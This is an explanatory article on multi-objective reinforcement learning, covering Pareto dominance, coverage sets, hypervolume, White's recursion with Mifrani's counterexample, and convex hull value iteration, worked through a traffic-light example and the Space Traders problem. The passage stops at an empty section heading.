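# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with sets of value vectors, and whether preferences can be chosen after training

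## Background: learning from several rewards at once

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from several reward signals instead of one. Each signal stands for a separate goal, and the goals usually conflict. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a lake behind a dam. Farmers downstream want the lake full before the irrigation season, while people on its shores want it low enough not to flood. Designers usually combine the goals into one number before training. They then fix the trade-off before anyone has seen which trade-offs are possible, and they have to train the agent again if they change their minds. Some multi-objective algorithms instead learn a set of behaviours, each suited to a different balance of the goals, and the user decides how much each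 goal matters after training.

### Learning from one reward

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) uses a traffic light as an example. A state is the number of vehicles waiting in each lane, an action is a choice of which direction gets a green light, and the reward is minus the total number of vehicles waiting.

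A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same circumstances, and stochastic if it draws the action at random according to set probabilities. It is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state, not on the time or on what happened before. "Give green to the longer queue" is a policy both deterministic and stationary. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each collects, shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The sum is the discounted return:

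r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Chance affects the return, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return when the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on.

In a small example from Röpke, ten vehicles wait north–south and four wait east–west. A green phase clears its whole queue, one new vehicle arrives on each side before the next decision, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If north–south gets green first, the total queue is 14, then 6, then stays at 3, which gives a Q-value of −14 − 5.4 − 24.3 = −43.7. If east–west gets green first, the total queue is 14, then 12, then stays at 3, and the Q-value is −49.1, so starting with north–south is better by 5.4.

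An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot do this sum in advance. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q-values from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

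The maximum is taken over all the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the table holds −40 for giving east–west green in the state above, and α is 0.5. The agent takes that action, receives a reward of −14, and now faces eleven vehicles north–south and one east–west. If the table's entries for this new state are −39 for north–south green and −48 for east–west green, the maximum is −39. The bracket comes to −14 + 0.9 × (−39) + 40 = −9.1, and the entry drops from −40 to −44.55.

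Taking the maximum assumes that the agent will act as well as it can from the next state onward. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe the maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from there. It also discards information, since only one number per state is passed back and the −48 is not reflected in the earlier state. With a single reward this loss does no harm, because every such process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and the largest Q-value in each state is enough to find it. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability one if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also requires the values to be stored in a table; with other ways of storing them,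 Q-learning may not converge correctly.

### From a number to a vector

Now suppose the traffic light has two rewards, one for vehicles that get through and one for pedestrian safety. Each step yields a vector of two numbers. A policy's expected discounted return is also a vector, called its value vector, with one number per objective. The formula is the same as before, except that each r is a vector.

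In an invented example, policy A has long green phases and achieves (8, 2). Policy B has shorter phases and a pause for pedestrians, and achieves (5, 6). Policy C is a badly timed version of B and achieves (4, 5). One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is better on both objectives. No user has a reason to prefer C to B as long as more of an objective is never worse than less, an assumption that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call "quite a minimal constraint". Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, so if these are the only policies, the front consists of the vectors for A and B.

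Choosing between A and B requires a utility function, a rule that turns a vector of returns into a single number measuring how much the user likes it. The simplest is a weighted sum. A weighting is a list of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. With weights of 0.8 for traffic and 0.2 for safety, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.2. With equal weights, A scores 5 and B scores 5.5. A scores higher than B when the weight on traffic is above 4/7, and lower when it is below. C scores one point less than B under every weighting.

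Utility functions need not be weighted sums. For example, a user who judges a policy by its worse objective gives A a 2 and B a 5. If the function is not a weighted sum, the order of averaging and applying it also matters. Averaging the returns over episodes first gives the utility of the mean return (SER), while applying the function to each episode's return first gives the mean utility of returns (ESR).

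A coverage set is a set of policies containing at least one best policy for every utility function in a stated class, so the policies it needs depend on the class. Here, covering all weighted sums requires both A and B, but A alone is enough for users who always give traffic a weight of at least 0.6. A coverage set for all weighted sums is called a convex coverage set, and it can leave out vectors on the Pareto front.

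The achievable value vectors depend on which kinds of policy the user will accept. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, an agent that repeats one action forever achieves (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), and none of these dominates another. But an agent that tosses a fair coin between the first two actions at every step has an expected return of (15, 15), which dominates (10, 10). Strictly alternating between those two actions, starting with the first, achieves about (15.8, 14.2) without randomness, but the policy is no longer stationary. So (10, 10) is on the front only for a user who insists on deterministic stationary policies.

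There can be good reasons to insist on a deterministic policy. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a coin toss is an appropriate way to choose a patient's treatment. Hayes and colleagues would reject a reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes.

### One policy or many

Algorithms in the field fall into two groups according to how many policies they learn. *TREX* (2026), a work on explaining what multi-objective agents do, still uses this old division. A single-policy algorithm takes one utility function as given and looks for the best policy under it. If that function is a weighted sum, ordinary Q-learning is enough, because it can apply the weights to each reward vector as it arrives and learn from the resulting number.

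Multi-policy algorithms look for a coverage set. The simplest ones run a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different weightings, which Hayes and colleagues call an outer loop. This is easy to build but can be wasteful. In the traffic example, a sweep over eleven evenly spaced weightings, from all the weight on safety to all of it on traffic, would find B six times and A five times, so eleven rounds of training would produce only two distinct policies. A coarser sweep requires less training but may miss a policy that is best only within a narrow range of weightings. Later algorithms of this type use better methods to select the next weighting and reuse what earlier runs learned.

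An inner-loop algorithm instead learns many policies in one run. It stores several value vectors for each state and action, and it replaces the maximum with the non-dominated operator (ND), which removes every dominated vector from a set. *TREX* also classifies the preference-conditioned policy as a multi-policy method. This policy is a single network that receives the weighting as an input along with the state.

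### Three situations

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If so, a problem with several rewards could always be converted into a problem with one, and multi-objective methods might be unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues answer that the conversion takes two steps. Someone has to state the utility function, then build a one-reward problem whose return equals that utility. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

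In the first case, the user knows the utility function, including its weights, before training, so one policy is enough. Hayes and colleagues mention a traveller who must arrive at a set time, by a set means of transport and within a fixed budget. Converting several rewards into one is trivial with a weighted sum, but a weighted sum cannot represent a hard deadline. For such preferences, the approach runs into trouble because utilities no longer add up over time. Suppose utility is the smaller of two objectives, and an agent collects (3, 0) and then (0, 3). Without discounting, the total is (3, 3), which has a utility of 3. Scored step by step, the same behaviour earns 0 + 0, so an agent that learned from those scores would assign it no value.

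In the second situation, the weighting becomes known only after training. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system meant to cut both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost working hours, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market, so both objectives can be converted into money. But the price of credits changes daily, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can instead compute a coverage set in advance, when there is plenty of computing time, and then use each day's price to select the best policy from it.

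In the third, nobody states a weighting. The same transport system might run better with a new railway line that spoils a beautiful view. The designer may be unable to say what the view is worth, and a committee may be unable to agree. Here the algorithm lists policies with their outcomes, and people choose from them. Roijers and colleagues grant that the view could in principle be priced by how much value nearby houses lose, but they argue that this makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They say that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences for this reason.

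The operator watching the credit price and the committee arguing over the view both need the algorithm to produce a set of policies with their value vectors. They differ only in how they use the set, because the operator picks a policy by calculation and the committee by looking at the options. Hayes and colleagues later added other situations, including one where preferences keep changing, as when successive governments want different things from the same long programme of military purchases.

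They also object on practical grounds to settling the weights first. Designers who do so tend to adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable, and the effect of each adjustment is hard to predict. Doubling the reward for electricity, for example, does not double the electricity produced. As evidence they compare two studies of a wet clutch, which the controller should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single blended reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better than those in the first. This single application supports trying many trade-offs rather than settling for the first that works, but it does not show that an algorithm must learn them all in one run.

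### Hypervolume

A multi-policy algorithm produces a set of vectors, which experimenters often score by its hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area. Measured from (0, 0), policy A at (8, 2) dominates a rectangle of 8 × 2 = 16, and policy B at (5, 6) dominates one of 5 × 6 = 30. The rectangles overlap in an area of 5 × 2 = 10, so the hypervolume of the pair is 16 + 30 − 10 = 36. Adding the dominated policy C doesn't change the total, because its rectangle lies inside B's. No set of achievable vectors can score higher than the full Pareto front, which makes the measure convenient when the front is known.

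Hypervolume is still used; *MOCHA* (2026), a method for multi-objective co-design, takes zero on every objective as its reference point. Hayes and colleagues criticize the measure, mainly because a gain in hypervolume does not correspond to any amount of benefit to a user. In the traffic example, adding a policy at (6, 5) to A and B raises the hypervolume by 3, while adding one at (14, 1), which moves many vehicles but hardly protects pedestrians, raises it by 6. A user who requires at least 5 on safety benefits only from the first addition.

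The choice of reference point is also somewhat arbitrary, and it can reverse a ranking. If the reference point is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the policy at (14, 1) adds nothing, while the one at (6, 5) still adds 3. Two hypervolumes are therefore comparable only if both use the same reference point, and even then the set with the larger hypervolume may be worse for a particular user.

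## Why the maximum is replaced, and by what

Ordinary Q-learning can pass a single number back from each state because a set of numbers always has a largest member. Value vectors have only what Roijers and colleagues call a partial ordering, so a state with several good actions may have no single best vector to pass back.

### The Space Traders problem

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, devised a problem small enough to solve by hand. A trader starts at planet A, delivers a shipment to planet B and returns to A with the payment. The first objective is success, with a reward of 1 if the trader gets back to A and 0 otherwise. The second is time, which counts as a negative reward. Each leg has three possible routes. The indirect route is slow but always safe. The direct route is quicker, but pirates sometimes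 stop the trader. Teleporting takes no time but fails more often than the direct route. Any failure ends the mission.

| At | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1.0 | (0, −12) | – | (0, −12) |
| A | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 1.0 | (1, −10) | – | (1, −10) |
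| B | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

The last column gives the mean of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the direct route from B, this is 0.9 × (1, −8) + 0.1 × (0, −7) = (0.9, −7.9). Since the success reward is either 1 or 0, its mean is the probability of getting home. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) later used the same figures as a benchmark.

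At planet B only one step remains, so the actions' mean rewards are already complete value vectors: (1, −10), (0.9, −7.9) and (0.85, 0). Each action is less likely to succeed than the one before it but takes less time. No vector dominates another, so B has no maximum.

### Trying to keep a single vector

Replacing the maximum with the best value of each objective separately can produce a vector that no route achieves. At B it gives (1, 0), which means certain success in no time. The error then spreads to A, where combining each route with (1, 0) makes the indirect route appear to be worth (1, −12), the direct route (0.9, −5.5) and the teleporter (0.85, 0). But the only way to be certain of success is to take the indirect route twice, which takes 22 units of time.

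Such estimates can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose a user values one success as much as 85 units of time, which corresponds to weights of 85/86 on success and 1/86 on time. Scored in units of time, the indirect route out of A appears to be worth 85 − 12 = 73, the teleporter 72.25 and the direct route 71, so the agent takes the indirect route. At B, the indirect route is again the best option for this user, and the whole trip scores 85 − 22 = 63. Teleporting out and taking the indirect route back would have scored 63.75.

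The same flaw appears whenever each objective has its own Q-learner. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars studied a design in which a central arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. They found that the overall behaviour is suboptimal if the learners use Q-learning. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the problem to each learner taking its maximum before the values are summed, although the agent can carry out only one action. In its example, an agent can stay where it is or go to one of two goals, each of which matters to a different learner. If both goals are worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going to either goal scores 1 and staying put scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent stays put forever. Staying put scores higher because each learner's estimate for it assumes that the agent will go to that learner's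 goal on the next step.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this the "illusion of control" and finds it when ethical theories vote on an agent's actions. In one scenario, the agent can tell a lie and then push a large man. The utilitarian vote for lying is too high because its Q-values are calculated as if the push will follow, when often the agent lies and then does not push.

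Russell and Zimdars also propose training the learners with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent actually takes next. All the estimates then describe the same behaviour, and the overall policy is optimal. But the agent's next action depends on how the arbitrator combines the objectives, so someone has to choose how to combine them before training.

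A weighted sum has the same limitation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) describes a version of Q-learning that stores one value per objective for each action. It uses the weights to find the best action in the next state, then updates every objective's value toward that action's values. Because all the numbers come from the same action, no impossible vector like (1, 0) arises. However, the method has problems when the user's weights change.

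Suppose the agent trains with a success worth 60 units of time. At B the indirect route scores 50, the direct route 46.1 and the teleporter 51, so the agent passes only the teleporter's vector, (0.85, 0), back to A. The table at A then contains (0.85, −12), (0.765, −5.5) and (0.7225, 0). If the user decides after training that the shipment must get through, the safest policy in the table still fails 15 times in 100. A fully safe policy exists, but the agent discarded its second half at B, and reweighting the entries at A cannot recover it.

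### White's recursion

The alternative is to pass back every vector that some user might want. Douglas White set out a general way to do this in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). In *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (2020), Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas mention a 1980 forerunner by Daellenbach and De Kluyver that works backward through networks without loops. White's method also handles loops and random transitions.

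It belongs to dynamic programming, which computes values from known probabilities instead of estimating them from experience. (Pareto Q-learning, a later algorithm, learns similar sets from samples.) With one reward, the optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the mean reward for taking action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

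White's version has the same shape, but Q(s, a) is now a set of vectors, and each state has a set V(s) as well:

Q(s, a) = { R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) : v(s′) ∈ V(s′) for every possible s′ }

V(s) = ND( ⋃ Q(s, a) )

The union ⋃ pools the sets of all the actions available in s. A state where the process ends has a set containing only the zero vector. The non-dominated operator has a short definition:

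ND(X) = { u ∈ X : no vector in X Pareto-dominates u }

A set contains each vector only once, so two policies with identical value vectors take up a single entry.

In Mandow and colleagues' pseudocode, the computation for one state considers each action separately. It chooses one vector from the set of each possible next state, multiplies each vector by γ and by the probability of its state, adds them up, and adds the mean reward. It does this for every possible combination of choices, then pools the results for all the actions and deletes the dominated ones.

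If the process has a fixed end, one pass backward from the last step is enough. Otherwise, the algorithm starts with a zero vector in every state and repeats the computation. After n rounds the sets describe what the agent can achieve in n steps, and they approach the true sets as n grows. Unlike with a single reward, stopping after finitely many rounds can leave vectors for policies that are not worth keeping. This is because, according to Mandow and colleagues, one policy may dominate another in the long run without dominating it over any finite number of steps.

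The combinations matter when transitions are random. The agent does not know which state it will reach, so it needs a plan for each, and the value of the action is the average over those plans. Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021), in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two equally likely next states. The set of one is {(10, 0), (4, 4)} and that of the other is {(0, 10), (4, 4)}. With no immediate reward and no discounting, there are four combinations:

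- (10, 0) and (0, 10) average to (5, 5)
- (10, 0) and (4, 4) average to (7, 2)
- (4, 4) and (0, 10) average to (2, 7)
- (4, 4) and (4, 4) average to (4, 4)

The first dominates the last, so three vectors remain. Pooling the two sets would wrongly list (10, 0) as achievable, when the agent has only an even chance of reaching the state that offers it. The number of combinations is the product of the sets' sizes, which is one reason the sets can grow very large.

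With a single objective, the recursion reduces to the Bellman equation. One number dominates another exactly when it is larger, so ND deletes everything except the maximum. Each next state then has only one value, so each action has only one combination of next-state values, and V(s) contains just the largest Q-value. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) writes this as ND(X) = {max(X)} for a set of numbers X. In this sense, ND generalizes the maximum. Another generalization keeps only the vectors that are best under some weighting, which can give smaller sets.

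### Solving Space Traders by hand

White's recursion solves the Space Traders problem in two steps, starting from the end. At planet B no vector dominates another, so ND deletes nothing:

V(B) = { (1, −10), (0.9, −7.9), (0.85, 0) }

From planet A, each route leads either to B or to a failure. A failure ends the mission and contributes nothing further, so there is only one choice to make, that of a vector v from V(B). If p is the route's chance of reaching B, the candidates are the mean reward plus p × v:

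- indirect: (0, −12) + 1.0 × v
- direct: (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × v
- teleport: (0, 0) + 0.85 × v

Combining the three routes with the three vectors gives nine candidates, one for each deterministic policy. Two letters identify a policy, the first for the route out and the second for the route home, so DI means going out directly and returning indirectly.

| Policy | Calculation | Mean return | Dominated by |
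|---|---|---|---|
| II | (0, −12) + (1, −10) | (1, −22) | – |
| ID | (0, −12) + (0.9, −7.9) | (0.9, −19.9) | DI |
| IT | (0, −12) + (0.85, 0) | (0.85, −12) | TI |
| DI | (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × (1, −10) | (0.9, −14.5) | – |
| DD | (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × (0.9, −7.9) | (0.81, −12.61) | IT, TI |
| DT | (0, −5.5) + 0.9 × (0.85, 0) | (0.765, −5.5) | – |
| TI | 0.85 × (1, −10) | (0.85, −8.5) | – |
| TD | 0.85 × (0.9, −7.9) | (0.765, −6.715) | DT |
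| TT | 0.85 × (0.85, 0) | (0.7225, 0) | – |

The five vectors that remain are, in order of decreasing safety, II (1, −22), DI (0.9, −14.5), TI (0.85, −8.5), DT (0.765, −5.5) and TT (0.7225, 0). They make up V(A) and match the Pareto front that Vamplew and colleagues report for the nine policies. Without further training, a user who needs certainty can now choose II, and one who cares only about time can choose TT.

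All four deletions come from comparing candidates for different routes out of A. No candidate dominates another for the same route, so an algorithm that applied ND to each action separately and never pooled the results would keep all nine.

### Why deleting dominated vectors is safe

The algorithm can safely delete dominated vectors at B before it processes A, because none of them could be part of a good complete journey. Suppose there were a fourth way home, an old shuttle worth (0.85, −3). The teleporter dominates it, since it is just as safe and takes 3 units less. Replacing the shuttle with the teleporter in any journey cuts the mean time by 3 if the way out was indirect. The cut is 2.7 if the way out was direct, since the trader then reaches B only nine times in ten, and 2.55 if it was by teleporter. The chance of success stays the same in every case, so the algorithm can ignore the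 shuttle and work out nine candidates at A instead of twelve.

The general argument is the same. Take any vector in Q(s, a), and suppose that for some next state s′ it uses a vector v that another vector w dominates. Replacing v with w changes the total by

γ T(s′ | s, a) (w − v)

The plans for the other next states stay the same. The discount factor, the probability of s′ and every component of w − v are nonnegative, so the total gets no worse on any objective. It improves on at least one if γ and the probability of s′ are both positive.

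The algorithm might have deleted w too, because another vector dominates it. That vector also dominates v. If we keep moving from each vector to one that dominates it, we never return to an earlier vector, because every move is an improvement. In a finite set, the moves must therefore end at an undominated vector, which is still in V(s′). Repeating this argument backward from the last step shows that we can match or beat the value vector of any complete policy using only vectors the algorithm keeps. Mifrani gives a formal proof along these lines and extends it to infinite sets under some mathematical conditions.

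The argument relies on additive returns and on a user for whom more of an objective is never worse. Because it concerns mean returns, a user who cares about the utility of the mean return (SER) loses nothing from the deletions. But they may remove a policy preferred by a user who applies a utility function to each episode separately (ESR), since a policy with a worse mean can have a more attractive spread of outcomes.

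### When good parts make a bad whole

The converse is false, because a policy made of undominated parts can itself be dominated. Policy ID goes out indirectly and returns directly. Its second half, worth (0.9, −7.9), is undominated at B, and no other policy that starts with the indirect route dominates ID. But DI dominates it, since both succeed nine times in ten and DI takes 14.5 units of time on average, compared with 19.9 for ID.

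The individual outcomes explain the difference. A successful mission takes 12 + 8 = 20 units under ID and 6 + 10 = 16 under DI. The gap is much wider when the mission fails. Under ID, the pirates strike on the way home, after the long safe leg, so the mission ends after 12 + 7 = 19 units, whereas under DI they strike on the way out and it ends after 1. It is better to take the risk before spending time on the safe route, but a trader already at B cannot take that into account.

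None of the five surviving policies returns directly from B, so (0.9, −7.9) is useless to anyone who starts at A. The algorithm still has to keep it at B, because if the direct and teleporter routes out of A were closed, all three candidates for the indirect route would survive, including ID. Whether a vector at B is useful depends on the alternatives at A, which the set at B does not include, so the algorithm has to apply ND again at every state on the way back.

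Vamplew and colleagues designed the problem to show what happens when an agent instead applies the user's preferences separately in each state. Their user wants the fastest policy with a chance of success above 0.88, and DI is the one of the nine policies that fits. The agent would find DI by applying this rule to complete journeys, but not by applying it at each planet. An agent that does the latter rejects the teleporter at B, whose chance of success is 0.85, and chooses the direct route because it is faster than the indirect one. With that choice fixed, the options at A are ID at 0.9, DD at 0.81 and TD at 0.765. Only ID passes the threshold, so the agent chooses it, even though DI dominates it.

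Passing sets back avoids this mistake because the agent can wait to choose until the complete vectors are available at A, where the set includes DI. If it chooses DI, it must remember to take the indirect route when it reaches B. Vamplew and colleagues point out that existing algorithms did not always provide a way to do this when transitions are random.

### Whether every vector on the list is achievable

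The pruning argument shows that the sets omit no undominated value vector, but they could still contain vectors that no permitted policy achieves. According to White's theorem, they contain no such vectors, so V(s) is exactly the set of undominated value vectors. Researchers built on that theorem for four decades, but Mifrani showed that it fails for the kind of policy White had in mind, which chooses actions based only on the current state and the time.

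Mifrani's counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions. A search through all 64 policies of White's kind finds six undominated vectors from the first state, but the recursion produces 13. One of the extra ones is (30.0, −7.8). To achieve it, the agent takes the first action at the first and second decisions, whatever state it is in. In the first state at the third decision, it must take the first action if it was in the first state a step earlier, and the second action if it came from the second state. A policy that looks only at the current state and the time cannot make that distinction.

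The cause is that the recursion combines plans for the possible next states, choosing each plan independently. If two of those states can lead to the same later state, their plans may use different actions there, and the agent can follow both plans only if it remembers which of the two states it came through. With one reward the conflict never matters, because a single action can be best in the later state for every route into it.

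The problem disappears if policies may depend on the states visited so far. Mifrani searched all 16,384 such policies and found exactly the 13 vectors that the recursion produces, and a proof covers the general case. The theorem also holds for policies without this memory if every action has only one possible outcome, or if there are at most two decisions. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a package for the R programming language, lists White's method in its corrected form.

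So the recursion finds the correct set of vectors for deterministic policies with memory, which need not be stationary. Simpler policies may not achieve every vector on the list, and randomized policies may improve on it, since a random mixture of two policies can dominate a third. Space Traders has only two decisions, and B is the only planet from which the journey continues, so the trader can achieve all five vectors at A without remembering earlier states.

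## What a weighted sum can and cannot pick out

White's recursion leaves five vectors at planet A, but a user who judges policies by a weighted sum would only ever choose three of them. The other two, DI and DT, are on the Pareto front because no other single policy dominates them, but for any weighting, some other policy scores higher.

### Switching points in Space Traders

With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights affects the choice. Let k be the number of time units the user would give up to turn certain failure into certain success. A policy's score is then k times its chance of success, minus its mean time. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are k/(k + 1) on success and 1/(k + 1) on time.

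| Policy | Score | k = 60 | k = 80 | k = 90 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | k − 22 | 38 | 58 | 68 | 78 |
| DI | 0.9k − 14.5 | 39.5 | 57.5 | 66.5 | 75.5 |
| TI | 0.85k − 8.5 | 42.5 | 59.5 | 68 | 76.5 |
| DT | 0.765k − 5.5 | 40.4 | 55.7 | 63.35 | 71 |
| TT | 0.7225k | 43.35 | 57.8 | 65.03 | 72.25 |

The best choice changes where the two leading scores are equal. TT and TI tie when 0.1275k = 8.5, so k is about 66.7. TI and II tie when 0.15k = 13.5, so k is 90. TT is therefore best when k is below about 66.7, TI when k is between about 66.7 and 90, and II when k is above 90.

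DI beats TI only if k is above 120 and beats II only if k is below 75, so no k makes DI the best. It comes closest at k = 90, where it is 1.5 units behind. DT can't be the best either, because it beats TT only if k is above 129.4 and beats TI only if k is below 35.3.

Near a switching point, a small change in the user's preferences can have a large effect. The best policy is TI, worth (0.85, −8.5), at k = 89 and II, worth (1, −22), at k = 91. Raising k by about 2 per cent therefore gives a mission that never fails but takes more than twice as long on average, and no value of k gives anything in between.

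TI is also easy to miss, because its range of k corresponds to weights on success between about 0.985 and 0.989. A sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 skips this range, going from 0.98 (k = 49) to 0.99 (k = 99). It would train 101 policies, one for each weight, and find only TT and II. The range is this narrow partly because of the units, since success varies by less than 0.3 across the front while time varies by 22.

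### The convex coverage set

TT, TI and II form a convex coverage set for this problem. A set of policies qualifies if, for every weighting w, it contains a policy π such that

w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every permitted policy π′

Here V(π) is the policy's value vector, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues distinguish this set from the convex hull, which they define as the set of all policies that are best under some weighting. The hull can be much larger because of ties. If the trader may randomise between TI and II, all the mixtures tie at k = 90, so the hull contains infinitely many policies. The three policies above still include a best one for every weighting.

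If all the weights are positive, a policy that is best under them cannot be dominated, because any policy that dominated it would score higher. The Pareto front therefore contains a convex coverage set, but it can also contain policies that no weighting favours. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of guinea pigs in a maze. Each animal can reach one of four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. With weights that sum to 1, an animal should go to the first stash if its weight for hay is above 0.6, to the second if it is below 0.4, and to the third otherwise. No weighting favours the fourth stash, even though none of the others dominates it.

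Yet none of the other stashes dominates (0.7, 0.4). An animal that needs at least 0.4 of carrot and otherwise wants as much hay as possible would choose that stash. Its utility function is not a weighted sum, so a convex coverage set may leave out its best option.

### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, convex hull value iteration, computes such a set without trying the weightings one by one. It has the same form as White's recursion, but with a stricter test for what to keep:

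Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) hull( ⋃ Q(s′, a′) )

The hull operation keeps only the vectors that are best under at least one weighting. The algorithm combines the sets for different next states as White's does, then applies the hull operation again to the results.

At planet B, the hull operation discards the direct route, worth (0.9, −7.9), because it is not the best route at any k. It comes closest at k = 66.7, where it scores 52.1 and the teleporter and the indirect route tie at 56.7. With two vectors left at B, there are six candidates at A instead of nine. The hull operation then removes IT, DI and DT.

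Discarding so much at B is safe because a weighted sum can be taken piece by piece:

w · (R + γ Σ T v) = w · R + γ Σ T (w · v)

The total for a weighting w is therefore highest when the agent uses, in each possible next state, the vector that is best for the same w. A vector that no weighting favours at B cannot be part of a best plan at A. Barrett and Narayanan prove the algorithm correct by showing that, for any fixed w, their recursion reduces to the ordinary one for a single reward. The threshold rule in the previous section, which required a success chance above 0.88, lacks this property, so applying it planet by planet led to ID.

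Reducing the problem to a single reward also removes the need for memory that Mifrani found in White's method. For each weighting, some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set built from such policies is still a convex coverage set even if the agent may randomise or use memory.

Barrett and Narayanan tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent collects two resources and may be attacked on two of the squares. Six policies were enough for every non-negative weighting of the two resources and the attacks. When the algorithm adds two sets of n vectors by trying all pairs, it can take time proportional to n raised to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where d is the number of objectives and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. In the worst case, every deterministic stationary policy is best for some weighting, and the algorithm has to keep them all.

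The stored sets can also be used to infer an agent's weights from its behaviour. A trader who teleports out and returns by the indirect route must have a k between 66.7 and 90. A trader who takes the direct route out of A fits no k, so either the trader made a mistake or a weighted sum is the wrong model of what they want.

### Filling the gaps by randomising

A defender of weighted sums can reply that DI is not worth having. Vamplew and colleagues consider a trader who chooses at random before each mission, taking TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35. The mean return is

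0.65 × (0.85, −8.5) + 0.35 × (1, −22) = (0.9025, −13.225)

This value dominates DI's (0.9, −14.5). Any probability of II between 1/3 and 4/9 gives a mixture at least as good as DI on both objectives. An even mixture of TT and TI, worth about (0.786, −4.25), likewise dominates DT.

A mixture policy draws one of several deterministic policies at the start of each episode. If it mixes two policies, its value vector lies on the line between theirs. The choice of policies matters, because mixing TT with II to reach a success chance of 0.85 takes 10.1 units of time on average, while TI alone takes 8.5. With two objectives, the best mixtures combine policies that are neighbours on the convex part of the front.

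If the trader in Space Traders can randomise, the achievable value vectors fill a convex polygon whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. The Pareto front then consists of the line segments from TT to TI and from TI to II, and DI and DT lie below it.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general result by counting how often a policy takes each action. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value vector is then

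V = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

The frequencies satisfy linear constraints. None can be negative, and the agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives, after discounting. These constraints define a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. Since V is a linear function of the frequencies, the set of value vectors is also a polytope. This argument applies only if the transition probabilities are the same for every objective, as they are when one agent collects several rewards in one environment.

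We can also use the frequencies to replace a mixture with a stationary policy, which randomises in each state rather than once at the start. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in that state. For an even mixture of TT and II, the trader teleports from A half the time. At B, the trader takes the indirect route with probability 0.5/0.925, or about 0.54, because missions that went out indirectly are more likely to have reached B. The mixture and the stationary policy have the same mean return, (0.86125, −11).

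### Reaching a point and selecting it

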